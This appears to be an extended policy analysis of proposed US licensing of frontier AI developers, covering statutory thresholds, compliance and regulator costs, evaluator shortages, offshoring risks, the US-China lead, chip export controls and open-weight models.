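The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* gives a shorter list of developers that would meet Anthropic's threshold: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and potentially Meta. Meta clearly qualifies, because it reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train a model it released in 2024 and spends far more than $1 billion a year on AI. Nvidia probably qualifies too. In 2024 it published a model with 340 billion parameters, trained on 9 trillion fragments of text, which works out to about 1.8 × 10^25 operations under the usual rule of six operations per parameter per fragment.

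The framework from Anthropic (2026) spares small companies mainly through its financial thresholds, since its computing threshold is only a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. In 2025, Anthropic's *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* suggested a revenue threshold of about $100 million. Raising it to $500 million lets growing competitors stay outside the rules for longer, which a company trying to build an entry barrier would not want.

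The FRONTIER Act counts all the revenue of a company and its affiliates, not only their AI revenue. This matters for xAI, whose own sales might not reach $5 billion over three years. It merged with SpaceX in 2026, and SpaceX earns that much from rockets and satellites in a few months.

Whether a developer must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds, or just one, makes a bigger difference. Anthropic's test requires either high revenue or high spending, while the two upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act require both. Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever started in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the following spring and said it would sell nothing until it had built a superintelligence. A company like that could spend $20 billion and stay in the FRONTIER Act's lowest tier, with no auditor or verifier, because it had no revenue. The Secretary of Commerce could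 still issue an emergency order if danger were imminent, but until then the company most likely to develop something dangerous in private, without warning, would have the lightest supervision.

Another House bill has a similar gap. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill would cover a system that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If officials treated each new model as a new system, a new model would have no earnings from the previous year, so the bill would not cover it during its first months on sale.

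### Counting models or counting companies

Licensing each release would require many more decisions than licensing each company. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI projected that about 10 models would exceed 10^26 operations by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast between 45 and 148 such models by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. If Epoch's 10 is the starting point, that would be an average of 12 to 46 new models a year over three years, with more in the last year than in the first.

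These forecasts count models, but an authority might also have to examine changes to them. Under the FRONTIER Act, a "substantial modification" can include publishing a model's weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature, if the change calls for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The bill requires only a published report for these changes. If a licensing law required approval instead, the authority could have to make several decisions about one model.

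Kumar and Manning also estimate that a law covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would catch about 14 to 16 models a year through 2028. An authority could plan its staffing around such a steady number. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary could achieve something similar by raising the computing threshold regularly, which would be a good use of a power that otherwise looks lopsided because it only allows increases. The drawback is that if a model trained with 10^26 operations is dangerous, it will still be dangerous after the threshold has moved to 10^27, but the law will no longer cover it.

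Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating companies instead of models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. They would apply the rules to a developer once it passed a size threshold, such as a set amount of yearly spending on AI research and development. One of their reasons is that training compute has become a worse guide to what a model can do, since a developer can now improve a model by letting it reason for longer when it answers or by training it on a stronger model's output. Another is that some of the danger comes from what a company does as a whole, such as how it guards its secrets or uses models internally, rather than from any one model.

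The attack on Hugging Face supports the second reason, because it mostly involved a research model that OpenAI did not intend to sell. A company threshold is also easier to apply. Accountants already measure spending, a company knows well in advance when it will reach the threshold, and a university or a five-person start-up can be sure it will stay below it.

But a small company can still build a strong model. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of the model underlying R1 took about 2.8 million chip-hours and cost $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. That is roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, below both computing thresholds in the table. A spending threshold would probably have missed it too. Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach therefore works best if dangerous capability continues to depend mainly on money. A legislator who doubted that could add a second trigger based on what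 a model does in tests. Anthropic's framework suggests moving towards a capability threshold over time for the same reason.

### What compliance would cost a developer

Published estimates of the cost of AI rules mostly concern ordinary products, and they differ according to who made them. Researchers led by Andrea Renda, working for the European Commission as it prepared the AI Act, estimated in 2021 that a company without a quality management system would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank whose parent organisation takes money from technology companies, added the highest figures together and said that a business with €10 million in sales could pay up to €400,000 and lose 40% of its profit. The think tank's funders had reason to want the law to look expensive, while the Commission wanted it to look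 affordable. Some of Renda's researchers objected to the think tank's claim because many companies already have a quality management system and would not have to pay for another.

None of these figures covers testing whether a model could help build a weapon. The budget of the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the best-funded government body that tests frontier models, gives a rough idea of what that would cost. AISI's budget was about £66 million a year in 2025, and it tested more than 30 models in its first two years. If it had spent that much in both years, all of it on testing, each model would have cost about £4.4 million ($6 million) to test. The true cost per model was lower, because the institute also does a lot of research. But a licensing examination would be more thorough than most of its tests, so one could cost around $6 million.

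That would be about 4% of the $140 million run described above and 0.6% of a $1 billion run. Epoch estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive runs was growing 2.4-fold a year and would pass $1 billion by 2027. If testing costs grew more slowly, they would become a smaller share of the cost of a run.

Continuous supervision costs more. The only price on record is an unconfirmed $200 million a year, which The American Conservative says Anthropic will pay Accenture. A company that barely met the FRONTIER Act's top spending test would spend about $3.3 billion a year on development, so a $200 million contract would take about 6% of that. The expense would be noticeable but affordable for companies of this size, and too high for a developer that spent $300 million a year.

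**Delay** is harder to measure in money. Epoch found in 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. Amodei suggested a wait of up to 90 days before developers use a model to improve its successors. If a licence applied a 90-day wait to releases, and open-weight developers did not have to wait, the closed models would lose that whole lead. The order among licensed companies would stay much the same, because each would wait.

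Developers can evidently bear some delay. Amodei says that Anthropic put off pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, Common Dreams reports. The company chose this delay and could end it at any time. When the government suspended Anthropic's models in June, the company argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry "would essentially halt all new model deployments", according to FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter* (2026). Anthropic was defending its own products, but the argument is sound in general, because a 30-day review becomes indefinite if no model can meet the standard.

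### What the authority would cost

The American government's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), started small. Established licensing agencies have far more money.

| Body | Yearly budget | Staff | Work |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (US) | Up to $10 million in 2024, under an earlier name | – | Voluntary testing and guidance |
| AISI (UK) | About £66 million in 2025 | More than 100 technical staff | More than 30 models in two years, plus research |
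| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million in 2024 | About 2,800 | Every civil reactor and many other users of nuclear material |
| FDA, human drugs only | More than $2 billion | Several thousand | About 50 new drugs a year, plus generics, trials and inspections |

An AI authority would need fewer people than the NRC, which also inspects dozens of ageing reactors, but it would need to pay them more. Ordinary federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000, and the British institute has advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000. Frontier developers offer experienced researchers several times as much, largely in shares. Congress has dealt with this problem before by letting bank regulators and the Securities and Exchange Commission set their own pay scales.

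If the authority hired 150 technical staff at a total cost of $600,000 each a year, it would spend $90 million a year on them, about nine times CAISI's 2024 allowance. The five companies very likely to be in the FRONTIER Act's top tier must each have spent at least $10 billion in three years, or about $17 billion a year between them. The authority's payroll would be roughly 0.5% of that minimum.

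Fees could cover much of the cost. The FDA charges about $4.7 million to review an application for a new drug that includes clinical data. At that price, reviewing 15 AI models a year would raise about $70 million. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee is much more modest, since it has to cover only the cost of keeping the register. The office would need other money to license verifiers and handle emergencies.

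A supervisor that relies on verifiers has less work to do. If seven developers were in the top tier, the text before the U.S. House of Representatives would normally produce at least 49 regular documents a year, besides incident reports: 28 quarterly summaries of internal risks, at least 14 verifiers' assessments and seven audit reports. A few dozen competent people could read these closely but could not repeat the tests, and the FAA's experience with Boeing is a reason for the supervisor to have some staff who can.

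An authority that examined every model itself could quickly fall behind. AISI has tested about 15 models a year. At that rate, an office would just keep up with the models caught by the moving threshold, or with the low end of Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^26. If 46 models arrived each year, 31 would be waiting at the end of the first year. That backlog would be about two years' work and would harm competition more than any fee.

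### Whether enough people can do the testing

Even a well-funded regulator would need time to recruit examiners. Anthropic acknowledges in its framework that a mature system of independent evaluation "does not yet exist". METR and Apollo Research, two of the best-known outside evaluators, each employed only a few dozen people in 2025, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete for the same specialists.

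*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, examines OpenAI's proposals for a federal law and concludes that the most important requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods nobody has yet developed. It calls the proposals a sequence with unstated prerequisites, because the law would have to fund the methods before it could require the results. Licensing would require the same tests sooner, because applications couldn't be put on hold until the research was done. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful.

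Independence rules shrink the pool further. The FRONTIER Act bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and requires verifiers to report on the independence of their own staff and leaders. Such rules could exclude a former employee of a frontier developer who still owns its shares.

Fathom expects a competitive market of verifiers to form, but five to seven clients can't support many verifiers. Anthropic's framework has some useful ideas. Government could help fund new evaluators, and developers could pay into a common fund instead of paying their own examiner. An agency could rate evaluators on the quality of their reasoning and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. Eventually the government might do the evaluations itself. The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would use embedded government evaluators.

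The proposals allow very different amounts of time for the supply of auditors to grow. Hashim and colleagues report that the SI Force, a White House body on superintelligence, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic's framework would give them six months from the passage of a law. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, which Hashim considers far too long given the pace of the technology. He may be right about the danger, but a deadline a few weeks away will mostly redistribute existing auditors, and some companies may hire firms that have never tested a frontier model.

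The FRONTIER Act's deadlines for hiring a verifier happen to favour incumbents. Existing top-tier developers would have a year, starting when the Under Secretary first licensed a verifier "with capacity to accept an engagement". A company that reached the top tier later would have only 90 days, even if incumbents had already booked every qualified verifier. Congress could easily fix this by giving each newcomer a year too, or by suspending the deadline while no verifier was available.

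### Small companies now and the next frontier company

A frontier licence would mostly not burden small companies today. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, says the bill concentrates on "the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His description is accurate for the bill's expensive duties.

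It is less clear whom the lowest tier would cover. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a June 2026 draft, which Obernolte and Trahan later turned into the FRONTIER Act, excluded any developer with revenue of $50 million or less. The July bill dropped that exclusion from the lowest tier. It also counts the original training run when measuring a modified model. A start-up that fine-tuned a very large open-weight model might therefore have to publish reports and disclose incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million a day. However, the text doesn't make clear whether the start-up or only the original developer counts as having trained the model, a question the Under Secretary's rules could settle.

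Mondaq's *The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says that the June draft would not directly affect companies that only use AI or build smaller models, but could affect them indirectly. In its summary of Anthropic's bill, Baker Botts expects contracts between AI suppliers and their customers to start covering safety testing and incident reporting. A start-up that builds on a licensed model might have to accept new terms or answer its supplier's questionnaires, which would be a nuisance but much cheaper than applying for a licence.

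Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has proposed requiring every AI company, whatever its size, to hold a federal charter. A new authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, and Congress would have to approve the rest, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). The framework does not define "AI company", so it might cover a two-person business that sells a scheduling assistant. A company like Safe Superintelligence, which investors valued at $5 billion when it had about ten employees and no product, would need approval from Congress to operate. The plan would do little to protect incumbents, since it would also stop a company from owning both AI systems and the infrastructure they run on, which Google, Amazon and Microsoft all do.

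A challenger loses its exemption as it catches up with the incumbents, so a licence could still stop **the next company from reaching the frontier**. A $6 million examination won't stop a company that has raised $1 billion or more, but a year's wait for a licence might.

Altman's defence in 2023, that the cost of training keeps out nearly everyone anyway, is stronger for challengers that compete by spending. DeepSeek competed without spending as much. An American company that repeated its success with 3 × 10^24 operations would fall below every computing threshold in the table and could release its model without permission. That would be good for competition, but nobody would have examined the model. A threshold low enough to cover it would also cover dozens of ordinary models, and an office that tests 15 a year would need several times as many examiners to keep the newcomer from waiting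 behind them.

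## Whether licensing would push development abroad

DeepSeek trained its model in China, so an American licence requirement could not have stopped it, whatever its threshold. Critics of licensing expect that if the United States makes approval compulsory, more frontier development will happen beyond its regulators' reach. American developers could leave the country, or users could switch to foreign models or to open-weight models that no authority controls. There is little evidence that developers would leave. Users switching is a more serious concern, and the risk depends mainly on how long the authority takes to decide licence applications.

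### Whether developers would leave

An American frontier developer that wanted to leave would have no obvious place to go, because it needs chips, researchers and a great deal of money, and the United States has most of all three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power of the leading AI chips, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. Stanford's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at about $109 billion in the United States, $9 billion in China and under $5 billion in Britain. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG that uses Epoch's data, counts 104 notable language models from the United States in 2025, 62 from China, and 17 from South Korea, Europe and Britain together.

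A frontier developer could easily move some of its assets abroad. It can transfer model weights in hours, and a small company can relocate in months. Manus, a start-up that makes an AI agent, moved its headquarters and core engineers from China to Singapore in mid-2025. But Manus built its product on other companies' models and had no frontier training runs to move.

Data centres take years to build, but a developer can rent one. Anthropic and OpenAI already get almost all their computing power from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that chips equivalent to about 20 million Nvidia H100s were sold from 2022 to 2025, and that about 9 million of those were available to rent. A developer going abroad would have to find enough chips to rent outside the United States, which in 2025 had about three-quarters of the computing power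 in the large AI clusters Epoch could identify.

The best-documented case of training moving to escape a rule comes from China. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, moved model training offshore to use Nvidia chips that they could not legally import. The companies themselves did not relocate. An American developer could avoid a badly drafted training licence in the same way, by renting a data centre in Norway. Congress could prevent this by applying the licence to any American company wherever it trains.

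The government also has some control over where the chips go. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. Qualifying companies with American headquarters are exempt, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A developer that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exemption and need a licence for its chips. Britain and Japan are not on the list, however, and the rule abolishes an export category for model weights that the Biden administration created.

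Some AI products have reached the European Union late under its rules. Google offered its Bard chatbot in about 180 countries in May 2023 but not in the EU until July. OpenAI released its video generator, Sora, in December 2024 and brought it to the EU almost three months later. In July 2024 Meta said it would withhold its models that handle images as well as text from the EU because regulation there was too unpredictable. Its complaint was mostly about privacy law, and the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models did not begin until August 2025. Most leading American developers signed the voluntary code that accompanies those duties. Meta refused to sign but kept selling in Europe, while OpenAI and Anthropic opened new offices there. No frontier developer appears to have left California because of SB 53 either, though that law requires much less than a licence would.

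### What happened with pollution rules

Economists have tested a similar prediction for decades, that strict pollution rules drive factories to places with lax ones. Michael Greenstone (2002) compared American counties that had to tighten air pollution controls with counties that did not. Over 15 years, polluting industries in the strict counties lost about 590,000 jobs relative to those in the lenient counties. Some of those jobs probably moved to the lenient counties, so the country as a whole lost fewer.

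Rema Hanna (2010) found that the same law led American multinationals to increase their foreign assets by about 5% and their foreign output by about 9%. The firms did not favour poor countries. Arik Levinson and Scott Taylor (2008) found that imports grew most in the industries whose pollution costs had risen most. Environmental rules therefore push some production abroad, but most production stays at home.

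The effect is larger in industries whose plants are easy to move, which is a reason for some caution about AI. But examining a model is estimated to cost only a few per cent as much as a large training run, and moving would save a developer that money only if the licence no longer applied after the move. Greenstone's results also suggest that a state licence would drive away more companies than a federal one, since moving from California to Texas is much easier than moving to another country. A state could avoid this by requiring a licence from every developer that sells to its residents.

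### Attaching the licence to the market

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 for the way companies around the world adopt European rules so they can sell in Europe. The effect is strongest when the market is too large to give up and when making a separate product for each country costs more than making one that meets the strictest rule. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung argued in 2022 that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread this way.

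The best answer to the fear that companies will relocate is that an American licence could cover sales in the United States. A developer in Singapore would then need the same approval as one in San Francisco, so moving abroad would give a company no advantage in selling to Americans. A Chinese company would also have to wait for approval before selling to them.

A developer can serve different models to different countries from the same data centre, so a licence to sell models in the United States would not stop it from selling an unapproved model everywhere else. A criminal abroad could then use that model to attack an American hospital. The licence would also not cover internal testing unless it came with conditions on the company's training and internal use.

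A large market gives a government no leverage over a company that is willing to do without that market. Chhabra (2025), testifying to a Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic, noted that the company refuses to serve customers in China or businesses with majority Chinese ownership. Chinese approval rules therefore have no effect on Claude. Similarly, a Chinese developer with enough customers in Asia, Africa and Latin America could ignore an American licensing requirement.

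### What a delay would do to the lead over China

Most estimates of China's lag are between six months and a year. Demis Hassabis said in January 2026 that Chinese developers were about six months behind, according to eWeek's *Anthropic CEO*. Epoch calculated the same month that Chinese developers had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

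How quickly a licence would use up that lead depends on whether the developer can keep working while it waits for approval. If it can, each release is late only by the length of one review. If it has to stop, the delays accumulate with each generation. The table assumes a seven-month lead, a new American model every six months, and rivals who keep to their present pace.

| Wait for each model | Lead if only the release waits | When the lead is gone if the next model waits too |
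|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 months | After about four years |
| 3 months | 4 months | After a little over two years |
| 10 months, like a standard drug review | None; rivals are 3 months ahead | With the first model |

The United States would therefore lose little of its lead during a short review of releases, but a slow review of training would soon erase that lead. This is a good reason to let a developer continue most of its research while it waits for permission to sell. It is also a problem for Amodei's speed limit, which might delay the next generation of models as well.

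The table probably makes a delay in release look worse than it would be, because the delay would also slow rivals. Chinese developers learn from American models once they are on sale, partly by training their own models on the American models' answers (a technique called distillation). If an American model came out three months late, they would have to wait three months longer to copy it. China's own approval system also delays public chatbots there. However, the gap is an average across many tests, and a Chinese model that is seven months behind overall may already be good enough for many customers, and cheaper.

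### Whether chip controls can buy time

Amodei would respond to competition from China by slowing AI development both there and in the United States. Stanton quotes him as saying "We can get the best of both worlds" by combining regulation at home with strict export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. He would also block China's remote access to data centres, protect model weights and trade secrets, and crack down on distillation. Infocom reports that he thinks tighter controls would preserve the American lead and give companies room to be more careful. President Trump, by contrast, cites the risk of China catching up as a reason for lighter rules.

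There is good evidence that China is short of computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese developers can use the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about an eighth of the world's supply, including chips they rent or smuggle. A second ChinaTalk analysis, based on how much computing Chinese companies seem to need, reached almost the same figure, though its writer acknowledges a lot of guessing.

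China would also struggle to replace American chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* forecasts that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1% as much by 2028 if it cannot buy foreign memory. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* reports that the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented, so developers will keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years.

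Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models become critically dangerous, but the American lead is only about seven months. The United States could slow down alone by a year and stay ahead only if chip export controls widened that lead considerably. The lead has stayed within the same range for years, despite controls that began in October 2022. It might have been smaller without them, but nobody can observe that. Anthropic also gains commercially when its Chinese competitors lack chips, which is a reason to check the argument, though it does not make the argument wrong.

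Smuggling is one way around the controls. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three men connected with Super Micro, an American server manufacturer. Associated Press' *3 men are charged with conspiring to smuggle US artificial intelligence* (2026) reports the allegation that they arranged for a company in Southeast Asia to order $2.5 billion of servers and sent at least $510 million worth on to China, using fake documents and dummy equipment to fool auditors. Trade statistics also suggest smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports.

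The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, shows how slowly the US government can act. According to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*, the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* cites a New York Times report that a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for another eight months. Nvidia says it had the department's permission. Lau and colleagues report that the department did not add Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies until 23 November 2026.

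Megaspeed denies breaking any law, and prosecutors had announced no charges against it by late November. Whether or not it broke the law, the government took about two years to decide what to do about one buyer, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models.

Renting restricted chips was easier than smuggling them, and it was mostly legal. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that before the November rule, a Chinese company could use restricted chips as long as they stayed in someone else's data centre outside China. UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China* cites the Financial Times as reporting that Alibaba was Megaspeed's largest customer. Renters have to share the equipment and depend on the owner's schedule. Even so, Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in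 the cloud* reports that Chinese developers were negotiating for Nvidia's next generation of chips on these terms.

The November rule requires a licence to send covered chips to any data centre in the world that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the limit at about 750 H100s. That many chips would take more than ten years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations, but less than four months to complete one the size of DeepSeek's. The rule therefore blocks frontier training that relies on very large amounts of computing power, but does little to limit efficient training.

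The effect of licensing depends heavily on enforcement. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case, so the licence requirement is not a ban. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can apply to chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers. But American officials may have trouble finding out when this happens.

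The policy could also change again. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia says it has since stopped deliveries of the main model. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that in November Trump suggested the United States might sell China its Blackwell chips in two or three years. A licensing law would probably last longer than any one president's chip policy. If Congress wants the chip controls to make up for the delay from licensing, it should put both licensing and the controls in statute. Amodei has asked Congress to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, including one that would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China.

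### Open-weight models

Chip controls don't restrict models that anyone can already download. Epoch estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in December 2025 that the lag was four to eight months. If an authority refused to license a closed model because it was dangerous, a model with similar abilities could be available to download within a year, probably from a Chinese company.

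It is less clear how many customers would switch to open weights to avoid the effects of a licence. OpenRouter, a service that lets software developers choose among hundreds of models, reported that Chinese open-weight models averaged about 13% of its traffic over the year to November 2025 and reached nearly 30% in some weeks. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that open-weight models from all countries accounted for 11% of business use in 2025, and Chinese ones for about 1%. OpenRouter's customers like to shop around, and Menlo invests in Anthropic, so the true share may lie between these figures. Businesses can switch if they want to. Airbnb's chief executive, for example, said in October 2025 that the company's customer service relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which he called fast and cheap.

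A licence could set stricter conditions for publishing weights than for selling access. The most useful condition would be a test of what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. OpenAI voluntarily ran such a test before it published an open-weight model in August 2025, by retraining a copy to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. The authority could also require a developer to offer the model on its own servers for a few months before publishing the weights.

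Another condition could require developers to leave dangerous material out of the training data. In a 2025 experiment, researchers filtered out text about biological threats, and the resulting models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on such text. The method does not protect completely, because the models could still use dangerous information that a user supplied in a prompt.

These conditions would apply only to developers within the authority's reach. The authority could order American cloud companies and websites not to host unlicensed weights from abroad, and forbid American businesses to build on them, which would stop most commercial use. A criminal could still download the files from a Chinese site and run them privately. Strict conditions would also discourage American companies from publishing weights, and leave users who want them more dependent on Chinese suppliers. The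 offshoring objection is strongest here, because the developers are already abroad and their product costs nothing to import.

### What an agreement with China would change

If China and the United States delayed their developers equally, the gap between the two countries would stay about the same and neither would lose customers to the other by being careful. An agreement to do this could also cover published weights, most of which come from those two countries. Hassabis and Amodei both said in January that they would accept a slower pace if Chinese companies did too, according to eWeek.

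Checking that the other side complies is difficult. The obvious method is to count chips and inspect the data centres that hold them, but the United States has had trouble tracing its own exports to a single company in Singapore. Amodei also wants both cooperation with China on safety and tighter controls on what China can buy, and these aims conflict. China's commerce ministry responded to the November rule by threatening countermeasures.

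The talks of autumn 2026 produced no agreement to slow down. In September Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping agreed only on a regular dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel and did not define which incidents it would cover or what each side would have to share. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying on 10 November that he also expected the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". If both countries had an approval system, shared tests would make it easier for each to trust the other's approvals.

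The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) also reports agreement on "minimum guardrails", a vague phrase. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for more coordination on safety, but Trump said the United States opposed global regulation of AI. These accounts describe no obligation on either country to hold back a model.

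Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the limit of what the US-China relationship can support, because China is near enough to the frontier to believe it can catch up. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* also quotes Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, who says that even for the warning channel, each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents. At the start of December 2026, the United States had no federal law requiring this.
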